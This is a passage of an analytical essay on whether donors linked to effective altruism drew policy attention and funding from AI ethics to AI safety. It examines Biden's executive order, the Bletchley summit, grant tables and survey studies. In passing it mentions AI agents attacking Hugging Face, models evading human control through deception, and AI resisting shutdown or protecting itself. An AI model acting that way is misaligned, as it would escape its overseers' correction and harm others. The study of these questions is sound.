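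But much of this difference has an ordinary legal explanation. Congress had given presidents emergency powers for national defence but no similar power over biased lending, and presidents have traditionally not given orders to independent regulators.

Biden also used his direct authority over federal agencies to address present harms. Section 10 of the order provided for minimum practices whenever an agency's use of AI affected people's rights or safety. Agencies would have to consult the public, look for discrimination, tell people that they were using AI, and let them appeal to a human. These practices came partly from the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, so Venkatasubramanian's work became policy in the same document as RAND's. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League, called the order "quite comprehensive".

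The people with EA-linked funding also failed to get their boldest request, which was licensing for advanced AI. In April 2023 Alstott emailed around a detailed licensing plan, which he said he had shared with about 40 congressional staffers. Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted licences too. Biden's order did not require licences, and Congress has not passed a licensing law since.

RAND's access predated Open Philanthropy's 2023 grants. Alstott and RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, had both already worked in Biden's White House. Donor money had helped Matheny's career earlier, when he was the founding director of CSET. But he had run the intelligence agencies' research office before that, so officials in Washington would probably have noticed him anyway.

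While in the White House, Matheny hired Ben Buchanan from CSET. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary and the government reimbursed it, according to documents the Washington Examiner obtained. Buchanan told the paper that he had answered only to the president and senior White House staff. He is best known for helping to restrict exports of advanced chips to China, a policy that many people in national security wanted for their own reasons.

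People whose work Open Philanthropy had funded probably influenced the reporting rule for large models. Without them, the rule might have come later or required less. But the executive order doesn't meet the displacement condition, because it gave equal space to present harms and included some real rules to address them. President Trump revoked the entire order in January 2025.

### The summit at Bletchley Park

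The case for displacement is much stronger in Britain. Two days after Biden signed his order, Rishi Sunak's government opened an international summit on AI safety. The programme for the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) had four roundtables on risk. One was about misuse, including biological and cyber attacks, one about unpredictable leaps in what AI can do, and one about losing control of it. The fourth covered election disruption, bias, crime, online safety and global inequality together.

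More than 100 organisations and individuals had already protested about the summit in an open letter to Sunak. *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023) lists signatories including Britain's Trades Union Congress, the American AFL-CIO, Amnesty International, Mozilla and the AI Now Institute. The signatories complained that the summit excluded the workers and communities most affected by AI and dwelt on remote existential risks. Their examples of harm were people who lose a job because of an algorithm or a loan because of their postcode.

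Amnesty International (2023) separately made a similar complaint. Damini Satija, who led its work on algorithms, pointed out that Sunak had promoted AI as a way to catch benefit cheats the week before.

The signatories mostly blamed technology companies. Effective altruism doesn't come up in Cantwell-Corn's account of the letter, although it was already a common target of criticism.

The UK government had already answered this objection in its introduction to the summit, which said that bias, misinformation and automation were serious but that the OECD, the Council of Europe, the G7 and national regulators, among others, were already dealing with them. This is partly persuasive, since an engineered virus crosses borders in a way that a landlord's screening software does not, and the Council of Europe did adopt a treaty on AI and human rights the following year. But the argument depends on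 how strong those other efforts were. Britain's own was a white paper that relied on existing regulators and proposed no new AI law, so a union official could fairly feel that the government had given bias a lower priority.

Some academics thought the whole approach too technical. Before the summit, the philosopher Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson argued in *AI safety on whose terms?* that only research on society and technology together could limit AI's dangers, present or future. Nelson had led the White House science office when it published the *Blueprint*. She and Lazar noted that Britain had just put £100 million into a new AI taskforce, while companies were cutting the teams that dealt with harms from existing products.

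EA-linked people were prominent in that taskforce. One was Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center and a former adviser to Open Philanthropy, according to Byline Times (2023). The government had also made his centre a technical partner for the summit. Bordelon wrote that researchers affiliated with effective altruism largely dominated Britain's efforts to regulate advanced AI.

This suggests that the donors' influence was more modest than capture. Christiano's centre knew how to test models for dangerous abilities, partly because donors had paid for such work when few others would. Their funding doesn't explain why Sunak became worried, but when he wanted experts quickly, many of the available ones came from organisations the donors had funded. Without them, the taskforce might have hired more people from universities, companies and the security services, and there might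 not have been a separate roundtable on loss of control.

### Other reasons to worry about catastrophe

When Sunak announced the summit in June 2023, hundreds of scientists and executives had just signed a one-sentence warning that compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.’s AI Summit* (2023) describes the mood among policymakers as panic. Geoffrey Hinton had left Google in May to speak freely about the danger. ChatGPT had been out for half a year, and its much better successor had come out in March.

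Donors also played a part in the one-sentence warning. Open Philanthropy gave the Center for AI Safety $5.2 million the year before the centre organised it. Good organisers can turn many people's private worry into a single news story. But the statement mattered because of who signed it, and a grant to a small nonprofit is unlikely to have changed the minds of Hinton and the heads of the leading AI companies.

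Those companies could reach a prime minister without fellows. The New Statesman (2026) reported that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, briefed Sunak in 2023 on whether AI was an existential threat. In November 2024, Hassabis was a guest at the meeting of Keir Starmer's cabinet where ministers committed themselves to AI.

Many critics think companies like to talk about future catastrophe because it distracts from regulating the products they sell now. If they are right, company lobbying could have produced much of the 2023 framing without any philanthropist, and it probably does explain some of it. Altman's enthusiasm for licences was convenient for OpenAI. But the companies never agreed among themselves, and Anthropic's Jack Clark publicly opposed licences because they looked "like picking winners".

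Since then, a lot of the industry's money has gone to the other side, which suggests that much of the AI business doesn't see talk of catastrophe as good for it. Leading the Future, a political fund whose donors include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman, is linked to a $10 million campaign for a single national AI policy. Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* quotes reports that describe this campaign alongside state-level rules championed by groups with ties to effective altruism. Jacobin's *The “Moderate” Think Tank Pushing Dems to Loosen AI Rules* (2026) reported that the board of a think tank arguing for lighter AI rules included a major Democratic donor with a stake in the chipmaker Nvidia.

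Security officials had their own reasons to worry about AI, because preventing biological weapons and cyberattacks was their job long before they had heard of effective altruism. The part of Section 4 of Biden's order that covers foreign customers who rent American computers to train AI relies on a national emergency over hacking that President Obama declared in April 2015.

If the donors changed what governments worried about in 2023, they most likely did so on loss of control. No government department was responsible for that risk, and for years almost the only people paid to think about it were those the donors supported. On weapons and hacking, by contrast, the donors were pushing in a direction that many powerful people already favoured.

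### Decisions in 2025 and 2026

Both countries changed governments after the summit, which makes it easier to judge whether the framing depended on the donors' friends. Sunak's taskforce had grown into the AI Safety Institute, and Starmer's Labour government renamed it the AI Security Institute seven months after taking office. The technology secretary wrote to a parliamentary committee that the new name reflected a focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse (Kyle, 2025). The government also said the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech" (Fortune, 2025).

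Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute said he was deeply concerned that the government agency had dropped its focus on bias in AI (The Independent, *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*). The AI Now Institute (2025) was more worried about the agency's new partnership with a Ministry of Defence laboratory, because it thought the most advanced models were too vulnerable to hacking for military use.

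Peter Kyle insisted that the institute's work would not change, and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had been about security from the start. Hogarth meant to reassure people, but the groups that had protested in 2023 may have taken his statement as an admission.

In June 2025, the U.S. Department of Commerce turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (*Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, 2025). The new center would focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025). CIO Dive reported that Lutnick complained people had long used national security as a cover for "censorship and regulations".

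British officials said outright that their institute would not focus on bias, and the Trump administration revoked Biden's civil rights provisions with the rest of his order. These decisions plainly displaced AI ethics, but it is hard to blame EA-linked donors for the American ones, because the administration disliked those donors and was hostile to AI ethics for its own political reasons. Weapons and hacking stayed on the administration's list of AI risks, so by 2025 their place there no longer depended on the donors' support, if it ever had.

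Loss of control fared worse, because Lutnick's list omitted it. Biden's order had defined the models it covered partly by their potential to evade human control through deception. Of the dangers in the order, this one most plausibly depended on donor-funded advisers, so its absence after they lost their access is some evidence that their access had mattered.

By 2026, policymakers were persuaded mostly by what AI models could do. Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which sets up a classified process for assessing what AI models can do in cyberattacks and a way to choose "trusted partners" who get early access to new models. The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* includes a proposal to have outsiders check these assessments.

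The order followed the announcement of Mythos, an Anthropic model that raised fears about how fast AI could find security holes. Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines of Trump’s new executive order on AI* reports that a coordinated government response came roughly two months after the announcement. The White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and the National Cyber Director's office were central to that response, according to Horizon Launchpad's *Who’s doing what on AI security in the US government?*. Neither was an obvious ally of effective altruism. A critic could reply that Moskovitz helped to pay for Anthropic's early growth, and so for Mythos. That is true, but the objection is closer to Timnit Gebru's complaint about speeding up AI than to a complaint about policy advice.

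Venkatasubramanian feared that Congress would cause displacement by passing one law about catastrophe and then losing interest in AI. This could still happen, but nobody can check yet because Congress hasn't passed a comprehensive AI law, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Pixel Envy quotes.

### The charge from opponents of regulation

People who want little or no regulation of AI now make accusations against EA-linked donors too. Cruz's 2024 letter was an early example. In it, he complained that the government's safety standards were "woke" and wrongly called Open Philanthropy "the charitable arm of these AI companies". He feared that people around RAND would help officials censor conservatives in the name of fighting misinformation, while civil rights groups feared that the same people would make officials forget about bias and misinformation.

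David Sacks, who advised Trump on AI, made the broader charge that a $1 billion plot had turned Americans against the technology. *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Eva Roytburg, 2025) reports that he called the alleged plotters a "Doomer Industrial Complex" and relied on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who has mapped hundreds of groups concerned with AI and existential risk. Weiss-Blatt estimates that Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn, Sam Bankman-Fried and the cryptocurrency founder Vitalik Buterin have together put more than $1 billion into such work. As evidence that the money had worked, Sacks cited a poll in which 83% of people in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39% in the United States.

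The poll can't bear much weight. China and the United States differ in many ways besides how much Dustin Moskovitz has spent there.

Bull Moose Project's *The $43 Billion Machine* gives a larger figure, counting $3.9 billion in grants from Coefficient Giving as part of a partisan donor network, alongside $135 million that Moskovitz has given to Democrats. Most of Coefficient Giving's grants have gone to causes other than AI, such as malaria, so the total is a poor measure of its spending on AI policy.

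Critics on the two sides contradict each other about whom the donors serve. AlgorithmWatch, a European group that works on present harms, holds that longtermism and effective altruism receive outsized resources because they suit Silicon Valley and its political allies, especially the current US administration. Sacks, who served in that administration, thought the same donors were paying to turn Americans against its AI policy.

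Sacks's version also fits poorly with what Americans fear. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism and mostly defends it, told Roytburg that people worry far more about cheating, bias and job loss than about extinction, though he cited no survey. If he is right, donors spent a billion dollars on extinction risk while the public worried more about other problems, several of which belong to AI ethics.

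## Whether safety took money and attention from AI ethics

AI ethics could have lost money and attention to AI safety even if most people still worry more about bias than about extinction, because a research field depends on grants, press coverage and officials' time. In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, Häggström (2024) quotes a critic who complained that AI safety "sucks all the oxygen out of the room", and asks whether this is true.

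Olle Häggström, a mathematician who has taught AI ethics, says his sympathies are mostly with AI safety. He found that nearly all the calls for the other side to back off came from AI ethics, though he had expected each camp to accuse the other of taking attention away from it. He doesn't conclude that the ethicists are to blame for the quarrel, and he would be wrong to, because well-funded groups seldom complain that others are taking their money.

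### A fixed pool or a growing one

Häggström describes two ways a boom in AI safety could affect AI ethics. If the two fields share a fixed pool of money and attention, AI ethics loses whatever AI safety gains. But alarm about AI safety might also make people take AI's effects on society more seriously in general. The pool would then grow, and some of the increase would go to AI ethics.

The arithmetic is the same in both cases. Call the resources of AI safety A, those of AI ethics B and the total C. As long as nothing counts twice, the change in B equals the change in C minus the change in A:

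ΔB = ΔC − ΔA

Suppose AI safety grows from 10 to 30, and AI ethics starts at 40:

| | Before | After, if the total stays fixed | After, if the total grows to 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety (A) | 10 | 30 | 30 |
| AI ethics (B) | 40 | 20 | 50 |
| Total (C) | 50 | 50 | 80 |

AI ethics loses half its resources in one case and gains a quarter in the other. It gains only if the total, C, rises above 70. If C rose only to 60, AI ethics would still drop to 30.

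These three numbers can't establish what caused what, because ChatGPT could have raised all of them. Suppose the AI ethics budget rose from 40 to 50, but would have reached 60 if nobody had been talking about extinction. AI safety would then have cost AI ethics 10, even though its budget grew. Most of the evidence compares AI ethics before and after, but the critics claim it would have grown more without AI safety.

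*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) is similarly cautious about the claim that talk of extinction feeds hype and investment, which then distract from present harms. It suggests that a simpler explanation may be that ChatGPT caused the investment, and the investment made people worry about extinction. The paper accepts that technology executives who resist regulation and recommend self-regulation could well distract from present harms.

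Whether safety takes from ethics also depends on the resource. A summit has a limited number of sessions, so when Britain gave three of its four roundtables on risk to misuse and runaway AI, bias had to share the fourth with other topics. Total donations can grow, because people who have never given to anything related to AI can start.

### What frightening headlines do to public concern

The best experimental evidence on distraction is about the public. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online studies run between February and June 2024 with 10,800 different participants: 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third.

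Hoes and Gilardi had some participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read five about AI's immediate harms or five about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT rewrote real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that differences in tone would not affect the answers.

Participants then rated several statements about what AI might do. The main questions were whether AI was capable of causing an outcome, how likely the outcome was within ten years, and how big its impact would be. These are the effects of the existential-risk headlines, in points on the scale:

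| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (scale of 1 to 5) | +0.28* | | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18* | | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With so many tests, a few will look significant by chance, so they corrected for the number of tests. Only the effects marked with an asterisk remain significant at the usual 5% level.

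Reading about extinction made people somewhat more worried about extinction. In Study 1 it also made them more worried about immediate harm, which looks like spillover. People in all groups thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harm than existential harm, and more likely to do so, but they rated the impact of the two about equally.

The one result that supports the critics is the −0.42 in Study 2, where people who had read about extinction thought immediate harms would matter less if they happened. This only just missed significance after the correction (adjusted P-value of 0.051), so a critic might fairly object to a title that says such narratives "do not distract". But Study 3 deserves more weight because it was larger and had every participant rate all the statements instead of one from each category, and the effect vanished there. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI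 Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes was more cautious than the paper's title, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not *automatically* come at the expense of present ones.

Five headlines are also a mild treatment. They raised fear of existential harm by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, and on the ten-point version of the question in Study 3, the effect was not significant after the correction. Headlines that barely raised one fear were unlikely to displace another, though months of news coverage might do more.

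Other experiments support this. Häggström cites a 2023 experiment by Friedrich in which people who first heard about AI safety concerns became more supportive of tackling problems in AI ethics. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested campaign messages on 1,063 people and found that existential risk was the least effective theme in every demographic group. Risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people, so extinction risk doesn't seem to compete very strongly with them for the public's sympathy.

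### Why donors and legislators are different

A survey participant can rate their concern about both bias and extinction ten out of ten, and many people probably would if the questions were alarming enough. But a foundation has a limited budget, and money it has promised to a safety laboratory can't also go to a fairness researcher.

Some measures in Hoes and Gilardi's first two studies came closer to a choice. They asked participants to rank risks, measured support for a petition on responsible AI and, in the second study, asked about AI policies. The paper's main text reports none of these results. But signing a petition is free, and participants weren't allocating a budget.

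The charge also concerns a small and unusual group of people. A senator's AI adviser reads far more than five headlines, talks to lobbyists, and has to get a bill onto a crowded calendar. A foundation's programme officer has a written strategy and a board. If a few dozen such people changed their priorities, it would affect AI ethics even if the average opinion of 4,800 Americans stayed the same.

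*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction. It treats Hoes and Gilardi's result as evidence against distraction in individuals, but says the result does not show what happens to funding, expertise, regulatory attention or institutional agendas. It contrasts their result with the argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential governance agendas can make documented harms harder to see.

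According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, Britain's House of Lords called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and warned that they must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues. This could suggest either that legislators can resist such distraction or that they had already seen it happen.

### Searches and followers after the alarm of 2023

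Häggström also cites a December 2023 historical check by Grunewald, who works in AI governance and disclosed that he is closer to the safety camp. That spring, GPT-4 and two open letters had put AI extinction on the front pages, and several well-known critics had said the topic was drawing attention away from present harms. Grunewald noticed that hardly anyone on either side had looked at the evidence.

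Google searches for "AI ethics", "algorithmic bias", the AI Now Institute and Joy Buolamwini's Algorithmic Justice League were all higher after the alarm than in the months before it. This is only a before-and-after comparison, and people were searching for everything to do with AI in 2023.

Grunewald therefore tried to separate the effect of interest in existential risk from that of general interest in AI. He assumed that general interest in AI drives searches for both existential risk and each ethics topic, and that nothing else drives both. For most topics, the remaining effect of interest in existential risk was too small to tell from zero. It was positive for the linguist Emily Bender, a prominent critic of the AI industry (0.4 standard deviations), and for the Algorithmic Justice League (0.3), and negative for copyright (−0.3). A change of 0.3 standard deviations is fairly small, about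 enough to move a topic from an average week to one busier than 62% of weeks.

He named copyright as the only possible exception among present harms, and gave it little weight because people search for copyright for many reasons unrelated to AI. But his figures also show a small negative effect for "AI ethics", the search term closest to the subject of the dispute, with a 95% interval from −0.24 to −0.02.

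The model is weak, as Grunewald admitted, and its individual estimates are not very reliable. If a newspaper quotes Geoffrey Hinton on extinction and Timnit Gebru in reply, some readers will look up both, and the model will treat this as interest in extinction causing interest in Gebru. It also estimated that interest in existential risk slightly reduces interest in Paul Christiano, even though he works on existential risk.

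Ethics advocates gained Twitter followers faster during and after the alarm about extinction than before it, and Bender, Meredith Whittaker and Arvind Narayanan each had a sudden jump. Whittaker had called the extinction story a "ghost story", and reporters who wanted a sceptic knew to call her. The quarrel probably brought some ethics advocates a bigger audience, but the follower counts don't show whether the new followers took an interest in ethics concerns such as mortgage software.

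### Grants to two ethics groups

Grunewald also looked up grants from the Ford and MacArthur foundations, two of the main funders of AI ethics, and found that ethics groups were still getting large ones in 2023. He pointed out that foundations can take months to approve a grant, so money awarded that August may reflect decisions made before the alarm.

Later grants are a better test. The table combines his list with the donors' records, such as Ford Foundation's *Core support for the Algorithmic Justice League* and MacArthur Foundation's *The Distributed Artificial Intelligence Research Institute*. The last column shows the amount per year, because a grant that looks large can provide little each year when it is spread over five years.

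| Recipient | Donor | Year | Amount | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic Justice League | Ford Foundation | 2020 | $121,330 | $121,000 |
| | Ford Foundation | 2021 | $570,000 | $114,000 |
| | Ford Foundation | 2023 | $1.33 million | $443,000 |
| | MacArthur Foundation | 2023 | $500,000 | $250,000 |
| | Heising-Simons Foundation | 2023 | $400,000 | not stated |
| | Ford Foundation | 2025 | $710,144 | $355,000 |
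| DAIR, Gebru's institute | Ford Foundation | 2021 | $1 million | $333,000 |
| | MacArthur Foundation | 2021 | $1 million | $500,000 |
| | Ford Foundation | 2023 | $1.1 million | $550,000 |
| | Ford Foundation | 2025 | $1.25 million | $714,000 |
| | MacArthur Foundation | 2025 | $800,000 | $436,000 |

The Algorithmic Justice League and DAIR both did well in 2023, when AI safety was supposedly taking attention away from them. Ford's new grant to the League that year paid almost four times as much per year as the one before. Since then, their funding has been more mixed. Ford raised its support for DAIR again, but its latest grant to the League is a fifth smaller per year than the 2023 one, and MacArthur's latest grant to DAIR is somewhat smaller per year than its first. Of the Ford grants to the League in the table, only the newest is still running.

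Funding for AI ethics doesn't seem to have collapsed, but it doesn't seem to have grown much like funding for AI safety, where Coefficient Giving roughly doubled its commitments between 2024 and 2025. The grants to DAIR in the table total $5.15 million over about five years, while the nonprofit that investigated the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face runs on a single grant of $36 million, as Stan reported.

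Two organisations are a small sample, and both are among the best known in AI ethics. If donors were cutting back, they would probably drop lesser-known groups first.

### The large foundation pledges

On 1 November 2023, the day Britain's AI safety summit opened, ten American foundations announced a joint effort on AI in the public interest. According to Ford Foundation's *Philanthropies launch new initiative to ensure AI advances the public interest*, they were "collectively contributing more than $200 million". Open Society Foundations' *Open Society and Other Funders Launch New Initiative* describes the same sum as money the foundations "have" invested in the field, so some of it, and possibly most, was not new. Neither announcement gave a period for the spending.

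The next pledge was bigger and clearer. MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI commits $500 million to build a people-centered future for AI* announced a five-year programme in October 2025, again with ten foundations. Six of them had also joined the 2023 pledge, so adding the two sums could count some money twice.

$500 million over five years is $100 million a year, less than a third of what Coefficient Giving committed to AI safety in 2025. Much of the $500 million will also go to work that few people would call AI ethics research. The founding members include the Mellon Foundation, known for supporting the arts, and the Lumina Foundation, which works on education.

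Humanity AI's shared fund made its first grants in May 2026. Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* lists $500,000 each for DAIR and the AI Now Institute, on top of the earlier grants, and $3 million for a project led by the research institute Data & Society that will bring people together in libraries to discuss how their communities use AI. Other grants went to a network for journalists, a group that defends students, and the Council on Foreign Relations. The remaining $10 million was for an open competition.

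Humanity AI (2026) opened that competition in September for projects in education, labour and the arts led by the communities that AI affects. Its *Open Call for Proposals* invites audits of AI systems but excludes projects that are mainly research unless they also advance community leadership and action. A computer scientist who wanted to spend two years developing a better measure of bias in lending would have to seek funding elsewhere. AI safety had nothing to do with this exclusion. The ethics side's own funders preferred organising to research, which is a defensible choice.

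### Whether any donor switched sides

There seems to be no public example of a foundation that stopped funding work on bias in order to fund work on extinction, which would be the clearest case of crowding out. Such a switch could have gone unnoticed, because foundations rarely announce what they have decided not to fund and nobody seems to have searched very thoroughly. But critics have had several years and a strong motive to find one.

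AI ethics and AI safety have mostly been funded from different fortunes. Ford has an endowment of $16 billion and has worked on inequality for decades. AI safety's money comes from technology founders and, increasingly, from AI companies. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, lists employees of the leading AI companies and the OpenAI Foundation among the field's funders, and suspects that much of Dustin Moskovitz's and Jaan Tallinn's wealth also depends on AI. He worries about what a crash in AI companies' value would do to this funding. Such a crash would threaten Ford's grants to DAIR much less, except to the extent that it also lowered the value of other investments.

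Moskovitz's money would probably not have gone to AI ethics even if he had never heard of AI risk, because his foundation favors causes that other funders neglect, and that would have counted against AI ethics. If his AI safety grants displaced any other spending, it was more likely spending on bed nets.

The funders of AI ethics specialised too. Humanity AI's five areas are democracy, education, culture, labour and security. MacArthur's examples of security are driverless cars and automated credit decisions, not losing control of an advanced AI system, and none of the five areas mentions human extinction. An AI safety researcher could make almost the same complaint about Humanity AI that ethics researchers make about Coefficient Giving.

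Criticising Ford for ignoring extinction or Coefficient Giving for ignoring bias would be unfair, because most foundations specialise. But the effects differ when one side has several times as much money. Safety researchers without Ford's support can go to a much richer donor, while ethics researchers without Coefficient Giving's support have to go back to Ford and its partners, which also have to fund libraries and journalists.

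Some funders don't fit this division. The Omidyar Network (2023), one of the ten foundations in the 2023 pledge, wrote that it wanted to steer AI away from "both current and extreme harms". MacArthur Foundation's *$10 million to advance AI by and for people* includes $2 million for the AI Now Institute to expand its work on national security and AI, four times what the institute got from the shared fund for its work on labour, climate and government. AI Now's objection to military use of advanced models suggests that it hasn't given up on present harms, though a critic might see the grant as proof that the security framing has spread even to the ethics side's funders.

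The Pro-Human AI Coalition, which has more than 50 member organisations, wants AI to be "safe, democratized, and fair". Its co-founders include Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute and Frank McCourt, whose Project Liberty campaigns to give people control of their own data. This is a sign that some people in the two camps now want to work together, but it is not evidence that money has moved between them.

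### Growth that might have been larger

This evidence doesn't rule out a loss like the missing 10 in the earlier example. Ethics funding grew after 2023, but so did almost everything else connected with AI, and ethics funding might have grown faster without the extinction warnings.

The critics' best case here probably involves donors who had no settled view. A hypothetical software executive who sold a company in 2022, was shaken by ChatGPT and wanted to do something about AI might have given to AI Now or the Algorithmic Justice League if there had been no AI safety field. Instead, an adviser such as Longview Philanthropy might have steered them towards AI safety. AI ethics has had no equally rich network looking for such donors. There must have been some people like this, and their gifts to AI safety would not appear as a cut in any ethics budget.

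However, alarm about AI risk may have helped ethics funders make their own case. The ten foundations announced their 2023 pledge when the world's press was already covering AI risk, and the timing was probably not a coincidence. They tied the pledge to Vice President Kamala Harris's announcement that day about where AI needed attention, so the White House may deserve the credit. But without the alarm, there might have been no summit that week, and Harris might have had less reason to talk about AI.

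AI safety probably took little of the money AI ethics already had. It may have taken some that AI ethics would otherwise have gained, but nobody has a good estimate of how much. Its effect on attention is harder to judge, because the public seems able to worry about both, while summit organisers have to choose between them.

Funding could soon become a more serious problem. Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, expects the stock market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI to create the world's largest charitable organisations and to shift the centre of philanthropy to Silicon Valley. The total will grow enormously, which ought to favour the spillover model, but the new donors will have made their money at AI companies, and many already know AI safety researchers as colleagues. A newly rich Anthropic engineer might have to choose between DAIR and a safety laboratory,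 which Ford never did, and DAIR's founder has spent years criticising Anthropic.

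## Differences of discipline, belief and politics as the cause

The main rival to the money explanation is that differences of discipline, belief and politics keep AI ethics and AI safety apart, and would have done so even if effective altruism had never had a rich supporter. For example, an Anthropic engineer with money to give away might choose a safety laboratory over DAIR without any encouragement from a donor adviser. The engineer may expect AI to escape human control within a few years, trust experiments on models more than interviews with tenants, and feel little sympathy for an institute whose founder traces the pursuit of AGI to eugenics.

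In *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) describe most of these differences but warn that the two camps are partly a caricature. In the caricature, ethics researchers care only about harms that are already happening and dismiss recent progress as hype, while safety researchers care only about extinction, treat it as a technical puzzle and got the idea from effective altruism. Plenty of people fit neither description. For example, someone can expect AI to do most paid work soon and still think that the power of a few companies is the bigger danger.

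Bristow and colleagues worry about "ideological sorting", in which people's opinions on separate questions line up so closely that you can predict the rest from one. They withheld some references to protect individuals, so readers can't check how common some of the attitudes are.

The rival account consists of several explanations of the split, based on differences in training, belief, morals, evidence and politics. Each implies that we should see something different if money had little to do with the split.

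### Training

Researchers in the two fields tend to come from different university departments. In *Measuring the Machine*, Rebecca Johnson, a former intern in Google's ethical AI team, argues that this difference explains much of the quarrel. Engineers and computer scientists, who dominate AI safety, usually judge a system by what it does, a view called functionalism. Many AI ethics researchers come from the social sciences or critical theory and lean towards constructivism, the view that people build knowledge and values out of their social circumstances.

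If a chatbot passes a bar exam, a functionalist takes this as evidence that it can reason about law. A constructivist asks whether its training data contained the answers, who decided that the exam measures legal skill, and what will happen to defendants whose lawyers rely on the chatbot.

The division is somewhat too simple. In much fairness research, computer scientists write a formula for fairness and measure how well a model satisfies it, which is a strongly functionalist approach. And some of the best-known writers on existential risk are philosophers who have never trained a model.

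If academic training keeps the fields apart, the divide should depend on researchers' degrees rather than their funding. A computer scientist who studies biased lending should find it easier to work with one who studies reward hacking than with a sociologist. A safety researcher paid by a university should find it about as hard to work with the sociologist as one funded by Coefficient Giving would.

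The best evidence on this is *Studying People to Study AI*, a survey of 93 researchers by Jessica Bo and colleagues. They recruited most participants through the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, and grouped all 93 by type of work: 32 technical, 26 sociotechnical (studying technology and society together), 25 in governance, and 10 in philosophy and other normative work. Technical researchers collaborated across disciplines less than the sociotechnical and governance groups did.

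Technical researchers also had a weaker preference for research on human subjects than sociotechnical researchers did. For serious harms that are already happening, sociotechnical researchers rated studies of people 0.74 points more useful than methods such as automated benchmarks. Technical researchers still favoured studies of people on average, but their preference was 0.32 points smaller.

Training evidently matters, though perhaps less than each side's jokes about the other suggest. But the survey grouped people by discipline, not by camp, and 77 of the 93 identified with more than one research area. The published results also don't compare people who had EA-linked grants with people who didn't, so the survey supports the part of the prediction about degrees but doesn't test the part about grants.

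### Whether AI could escape control

Bristow and colleagues write that disagreement about how likely AI is to get out of control is arguably one of the root differences between the two fields. Someone who thinks this is practically impossible will see money spent on preventing it as waste, or as a trick to distract regulators, while someone who thinks it could happen this decade will find it strange to spend the money on almost anything else. Much of the argument about urgency, resources and good faith follows from this disagreement.

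AI researchers certainly disagree about it. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with experience in machine learning and found two clusters of opinion. People in one saw AI as a tool that its owners can control, and people in the other saw future AI as an agent that might resist them. These are average answers on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree):

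| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| People generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off an AI that behaves badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| AGI is too far away to worry about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The differences are large, but the safety group made up only 9% of the sample. All its averages are whole numbers divided by seven, which suggests that only seven people in the group answered. Most of the safety researchers came from one fellowship in Cambridge. Only about 10% of the people Field emailed replied.

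Field also found that the least worried experts knew the least about AI safety. Of all respondents, 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the term, which refers to the idea that almost any goal gives an advanced AI reasons to protect itself and gather resources. Field concludes that AI safety researchers should explain their concepts better. That might help, but people who already worry about AI are also more likely to read about it, so worry may partly explain the difference in knowledge.

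The survey had no separate AI ethics group. It shows that computer scientists disagree about control, and ethics researchers would presumably have mostly sided with the sceptics.

If belief caused the split, people should change sides when the evidence changes, whether or not anybody pays them to. Geoffrey Hinton changed sides in 2023, when he was already famous and had a job at Google, so a grant does not easily explain his conversion. Shazeda Ahmed also saw many lesser-known sceptics become worried after ChatGPT. But conversions like Hinton's happened mostly among computer scientists, and much less often among the sociologists and lawyers in AI ethics.

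Belief alone does not easily explain the results of the 2026 conference survey. Participants rated several risks and put both human extinction and biased decisions in the high-risk group. Bo and colleagues found no significant difference between disciplines on how serious the risks were, yet the technical researchers still kept more to themselves. One interviewee said that the two communities' methods differed but "the mental structure is the same". However, people who go to a conference on "safe and ethical AI" are unusually likely to hold that view.

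### Moral outlook

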